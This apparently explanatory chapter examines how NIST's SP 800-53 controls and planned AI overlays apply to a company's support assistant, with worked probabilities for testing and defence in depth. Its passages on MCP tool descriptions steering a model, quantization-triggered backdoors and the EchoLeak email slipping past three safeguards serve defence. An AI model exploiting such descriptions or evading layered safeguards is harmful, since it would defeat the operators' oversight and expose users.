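Giving each cluster its own limited credential would have slowed the agents at Hugging Face. That advice is much older than language models. It comes under "least privilege", an entry in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a general catalogue of safeguards usually called SP 800-53. NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI, and its work so far gives some idea of how much of AI security is ordinary security.

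### Controls and overlays

A control is a safeguard written as a requirement, so that an organisation can put it in place and an auditor can check it. SP 800-53 sorts controls into families. AC-06, Least Privilege, is the sixth control in the access control family. Some controls have enhancements, which add more specific requirements. For example, SC-07 requires protecting a system's boundary, and SC-07(10) adds a requirement to prevent data from leaving without permission. Controls can also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-05 requires an organisation to scan for known flaws but lets it decide how often.

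Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. An overlay is a set of adjustments for a particular technology or setting. It can add controls to a baseline, change their wording, explain how to apply them or fill in details the controls leave blank. NIST already has overlays for areas such as email systems and supply chain risk. The AI overlays will be voluntary, and NIST suggests that organisations use as much or as little of them as they find useful.

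*Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported that NIST began work on the overlays out of concern about generative models, predictive analytics and autonomous agents. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and plans five overlays. The first covers generative AI, including chat assistants. The second covers predictive AI, which uses past data to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Two more cover agents, one for agents working alone and one for agents working together, and the last is for AI developers.

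The generative AI overlay covers the appliance company's support assistant. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the single-agent overlay applies too, because NIST expects organisations to combine overlays.

### The January 2026 outline

NIST started with the overlay for predictive AI and issued an annotated outline of it in January 2026 for discussion at a workshop (NIST, 2026). It covers a model that reads sensor data to predict when a machine will need repair and a model that screens job applicants' CVs. The second is closer to the support assistant, because strangers write the input.

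NIST builds the overlay by matching each attack in the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have and adapts those that need it. The outline gives eleven controls as worked examples and lists 48 more for possible inclusion.

In ten of the eleven examples, NIST adapts only the discussion that accompanies the control. For RA-05 it also fills in the blank for when to scan, telling organisations to do so at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. It changes none of the requirements themselves. This suggests that the catalogue is general enough to cover AI, although NIST calls the list incomplete and invites proposals for new controls where SP 800-53 has gaps. The 48 further controls also show how broad the catalogue is, with one on differential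 privacy and another on power supply voltage.

The overlay assumes that an organisation already meets the moderate baseline, the one for systems where a breach would do serious harm. MeriTalk, a publication on US government technology, reported that NIST does not regard the overlays as complete security frameworks, because they assume that safeguards such as access control and incident response are already in place. Federal agencies may have these safeguards, but many owners of AI systems do not. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, observes that individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run AI servers. These operators would gain more from the baseline than from the overlay. NIST asked reviewers whether it was sensible to assume the moderate baseline and said it would revisit the assumption.

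### What NIST has issued since

NIST first aimed to publish the first full draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than the outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. According to the outline, NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. The report on agents is last in the planned order, although agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

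The October update renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It followed an executive order of 29 September that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A model that sorts CVs is now "Predictive SI", though documents that NIST had already issued keep their old wording. The new abbreviation is awkward in this catalogue, where SI has long stood for the System and Information Integrity family of controls. SI-10, for instance, covers input checking in any kind of program.

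NIST's *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarises the January discussions, where participants asked for consistent AI terminology. Vassilev and colleagues issued a draft new edition of their NIST taxonomy on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents and ways to limit them. The previous edition supplied the list of attacks for the predictive overlay, so this one could supply the list for the agent overlay.

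Discussions of SP 800-53 often mention three other frameworks. The preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's broader framework for managing cyber risk to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. MITRE ATLAS is a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems. The US Defense Department has matched these methods to security controls in a guide that *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reviews. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of the main security risks in web applications, publishes similar lists for language-model applications and agents.

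### Three controls and the support assistant

NIST has not issued its overlay for assistants, but the predictive outline shows how existing controls might apply to one.

Much of AC-06, the least-privilege control, needs no change for AI. A support agent at the appliance company should see only the orders the job requires, whether or not the company has a chatbot. The control does need adapting for programs, and NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents "unique, non-shared identities" and restricting each to particular datasets, model files and machines. The company would use one credential for the document search and another for training, so that an intruder who broke into the search software could not alter the conversations used for training.

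But AC-06 assigns rights to people and programs, and the model processes everything in its prompt under one identity, from the customer's question to a supplier's manual. The closest control is AC-04, which covers the flow of information. *SentinelAgent* (2026), which interprets 20 of the catalogue's controls for AI agents, includes AC-04, but NIST's outline does not. AC-04 could support the labelling systems described earlier, but it could not determine which sentence in a prompt the model acts on.

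For monitoring, SI-04(02) calls for automated tools that analyse activity in real time. The company can use this control unchanged to watch for strange logins. With some adaptation, it can also watch for an account that sends thousands of unrelated questions, which may be a sign of model extraction. The outline also includes monitoring of model responses "outside of established parameters". A company can set such a limit for the length of a reply or the size of a refund, but a limit for accuracy is harder to set because a reply that recommends an unsafe repair may have the same length, tone and vocabulary as good advice.

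The outline neither adapts CM-08, the control for component inventory, nor lists it for inclusion. NIST partly covers the subject in CM-02, on recording a system's approved configuration, where it tells organisations to include machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings. It also proposes SR-04, on provenance. An ordinary inventory for the support assistant would list servers and packages, such as LiteLLM. The company would have to add the document store and the models and data from its AI bill of materials.

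The inventory should also record conversions, such as when an inference provider stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite research showing that an attacker can prepare a model so that this conversion triggers harmful behaviour. The original and converted files therefore need separate entries, and the company has to test the one that customers will use. Even a complete inventory shows only which files the company has, not whether they contain undiscovered backdoors.

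NIST's adaptation of one control, SI-03(08), seems wrong for an assistant. The control is about detecting unauthorised commands, and the outline recommends checking input for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This makes sense for sensor readings, which are numbers in a fixed format, but is much less reliable for CVs or customers' questions. A harmful instruction in those can be an ordinary English sentence, so the generative overlay will need different advice.

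A threat can also have a matching control that doesn't solve it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs 15 threats to language models with controls from SP 800-53. For prompt injection, it suggests checking input, enforcing access rules and applying least privilege, which is a sensible combination. But for jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its own rules, its examples include SI-07, a control for detecting unauthorised changes to software and data. A jailbreak changes no file, so an integrity check would not detect it. The paper also lists SI-07 for backdoors, but there, like a signature, it would detect only changes to a file.

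### Is AI security a separate discipline?

People who see AI security as ordinary security point out that attackers usually get in by ordinary means. LiteLLM's second compromise in 2026 began with a leaked key that nobody had cancelled. Yang and colleagues, although they strongly support special tests for AI, describe the main risks to AI servers, such as missing logins, exposed configuration files and compromised packages, as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that organisations can manage risks to AI with methods "similar to those required for any type of software".

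Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories argue that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers. Many of the mathematical attacks use tiny, calculated changes to an image or text to make a model misclassify it, and they may fail outside the laboratory. An intruder can achieve the same result by altering the model or its data directly. In an ordinary cyberattack in late 2022, attackers published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch's test releases. Python's installer installed the malicious package instead, and it stole files and settings from users' computers.

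However, Smith and Ingram assume in their comparison that the attacker already has access to the system. An attacker who has only the chat window may find it much harder to break into a server than to write a misleading message.

The existing control catalogue also works best on ordinary infrastructure. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored how well the Defense Department's guide covers different threats. The guide scored highest on attacks on Kubernetes and the small services that run on it, for which the catalogue has directly relevant controls on configuration, access, network boundaries and suppliers.

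The opposing view is that none of these controls can establish how a model will behave. Yang and colleagues divide an agent into infrastructure, tools, behaviour and model, and argue that each needs a different kind of evidence. A scanner can identify a server and look up its known flaws, but no fixed rule can determine whether someone can get a model to give harmful instructions. A tester has to try many approaches and count how often they work.

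They also describe an attack that they say has no equivalent in traditional software. A tool that connects to a model through the Model Context Protocol comes with a plain-language description that guides when the model uses it. The model treats this description as trusted, so a malicious one can change the model's behavior even if the tool's code is harmless. A code scanner that ignores the description would miss the attack.

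Smith and Ingram also support this side, warning that traditional assessments often overlook what an attacker may want from an AI system. Someone who breaks into a company's network usually wants data or more access, but someone who attacks a fraud detector may only want it to raise so many false alarms that staff start to ignore it.

Ordinary incident response may also be incomplete for AI systems. Those responding to a break-in try to remove the intruder and close the way in, but a model can give dangerous advice when there has been no intruder. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which considered malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST now lists updating its general incident response guidelines as a key area for future work.

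### A bug and a tendency

An ordinary bug usually has a definite cause. Once developers correct the faulty code, the input that exploited it no longer works, and a company can check whether it has the corrected version. A model's weakness may instead be a tendency to do the wrong thing in some fraction of cases. Further training can make these failures less frequent, but it is hard to show that it has eliminated them.

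Suppose the support assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations about repairs. If the company tests it with 100 typical conversations, the chance that it sees no failure is:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.905

The model would pass about nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the company would need about 3,000 conversations, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. An attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has the same 95% chance of success. In practice an attacker will do better by learning from each attempt, and can reuse any message that works. A failure rate measured on typical conversations can therefore greatly understate the risk from an attacker.

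Nobody wants to read 3,000 conversations, so testers often have another model judge the replies, as Yang and colleagues do. The judge makes mistakes as well. If the assistant really fails in 1% of tests, and the judge catches all of these failures but also wrongly flags 2% of the good replies, the reported failure rate will be:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298

That is almost 3%, and two-thirds of the reported failures would be false. The company would still have to check a sample by hand before deciding whether the model was safe.

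Those who favour ordinary practice can reply that such tests fit within the existing catalogue of controls. One of NIST's eleven examples is SA-15(01), on quality metrics, and the outline says that organisations should not deploy models that fail their own metrics. Under CM-04, on analysing the effects of changes, NIST warns that even a minor configuration change can alter a model's behaviour. A company that applied both controls would test its assistant before launch and again after each significant change. But the controls do not provide the difficult parts, which are the test and the passing mark.

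Ordinary bugs can also be harder to remove than the contrast suggests. According to Smith and Ingram, the AI library Keras added a safe mode to stop model files from running hidden code, but it still used the older, unsafe code for files from earlier versions. A company could therefore install the update and remain exposed.

Ordinary security methods can also be improved when the problem is missing information. Yang and colleagues found that general security scanners often fail to recognise AI software or understand its version numbers. For instance, the model server llama.cpp labels its releases with build numbers such as b7824, which a scanner designed for version numbers like 2.3.1 may misread. Their own scanner works in the ordinary way but addresses these gaps with more than 1,400 rules for over 75 AI components.

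The most practical response is to restrict what the model can do. The refund limit suggested earlier, for example, works no matter how often the model makes mistakes. As with prompt injection, such restrictions do little to prevent dangerous advice.

Past incidents cannot settle the dispute, partly because break-ins are easier to notice than bad model behaviour. An intruder may leave log entries and a large bill, while a customer who gets bad advice about a dishwasher may never complain. Model behaviour therefore seems to need its own tests and people who can interpret them, but this does not mean that AI security needs separate management. The same team should hold the test results and the list of permissions, because a bad result is often a reason to remove a permission.

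### Defence in depth and common causes of failure

Both sides recommend defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in sequence so that one failure does not decide the outcome. The benefit can be large. Suppose an attack on the support assistant has to get past a filter on incoming text, a limit on database access and a check on outgoing replies, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

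0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

So one attack in 1,000, or 0.1%, would succeed. Now suppose that the same administrator credential can switch off all three safeguards, and that attackers obtain it in 5% of attacks. Those attacks always succeed. The other 95% still face three independent safeguards, so the overall chance is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

This is about 5.1%, or 51 times the original figure. Of 10,000 attacks, about 510 would succeed instead of 10, and 500 of those would use the credential. Engineers call a single event that defeats several safeguards a common cause of failure.

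The table shows what happens if the company changes the arrangement. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time on its own.

| Safeguards | Attacks in which a shared credential bypasses all of them | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.1% |
| Three | 5% | 5.1% |
| Four | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three | 1% | 1.1% |
| Two | None | 1.0% |

Adding a fourth safeguard hardly helps, because an attacker with the shared credential can bypass it too. Two safeguards that share no credential are about five times as effective as three that share one. A company may therefore gain much more from separating its administrator accounts than from spending the same money on another filter.

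Safeguards can also fail together without a stolen credential. Suppose the company uses three filters built on similar language models, and each misses 10% of harmful messages. A message that gets past the first filter may well get past the others. If it has a 50% chance of passing the second, and then an 80% chance of passing the third, the chance that a harmful message passes all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. If the filters failed independently, it would be 0.1%.

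*SentinelAgent* interprets an older control, separation of duties (AC-05), as requiring at least two agents for high-risk operations. In a bank, the equivalent rule works because a dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague. But two agents running the same model on the same document may make the same mistake for the same reason. A human approver, or a fixed rule that ignores the document's wording, would be more independent.

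Safeguards can also stop failing independently when the attacker knows what they are. A 10% failure rate is an average over many attacks, but an attacker who can test messages in advance will send one that works. The EchoLeak email got past three safeguards because the researchers had found a way around each one. Multiplying the average failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance that such an attack would succeed.

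The appliance company could look for common causes by listing the safeguards that the holder of each powerful credential could disable. At LiteLLM, the list for the GitHub owner's token would have included the approval rules for releases.
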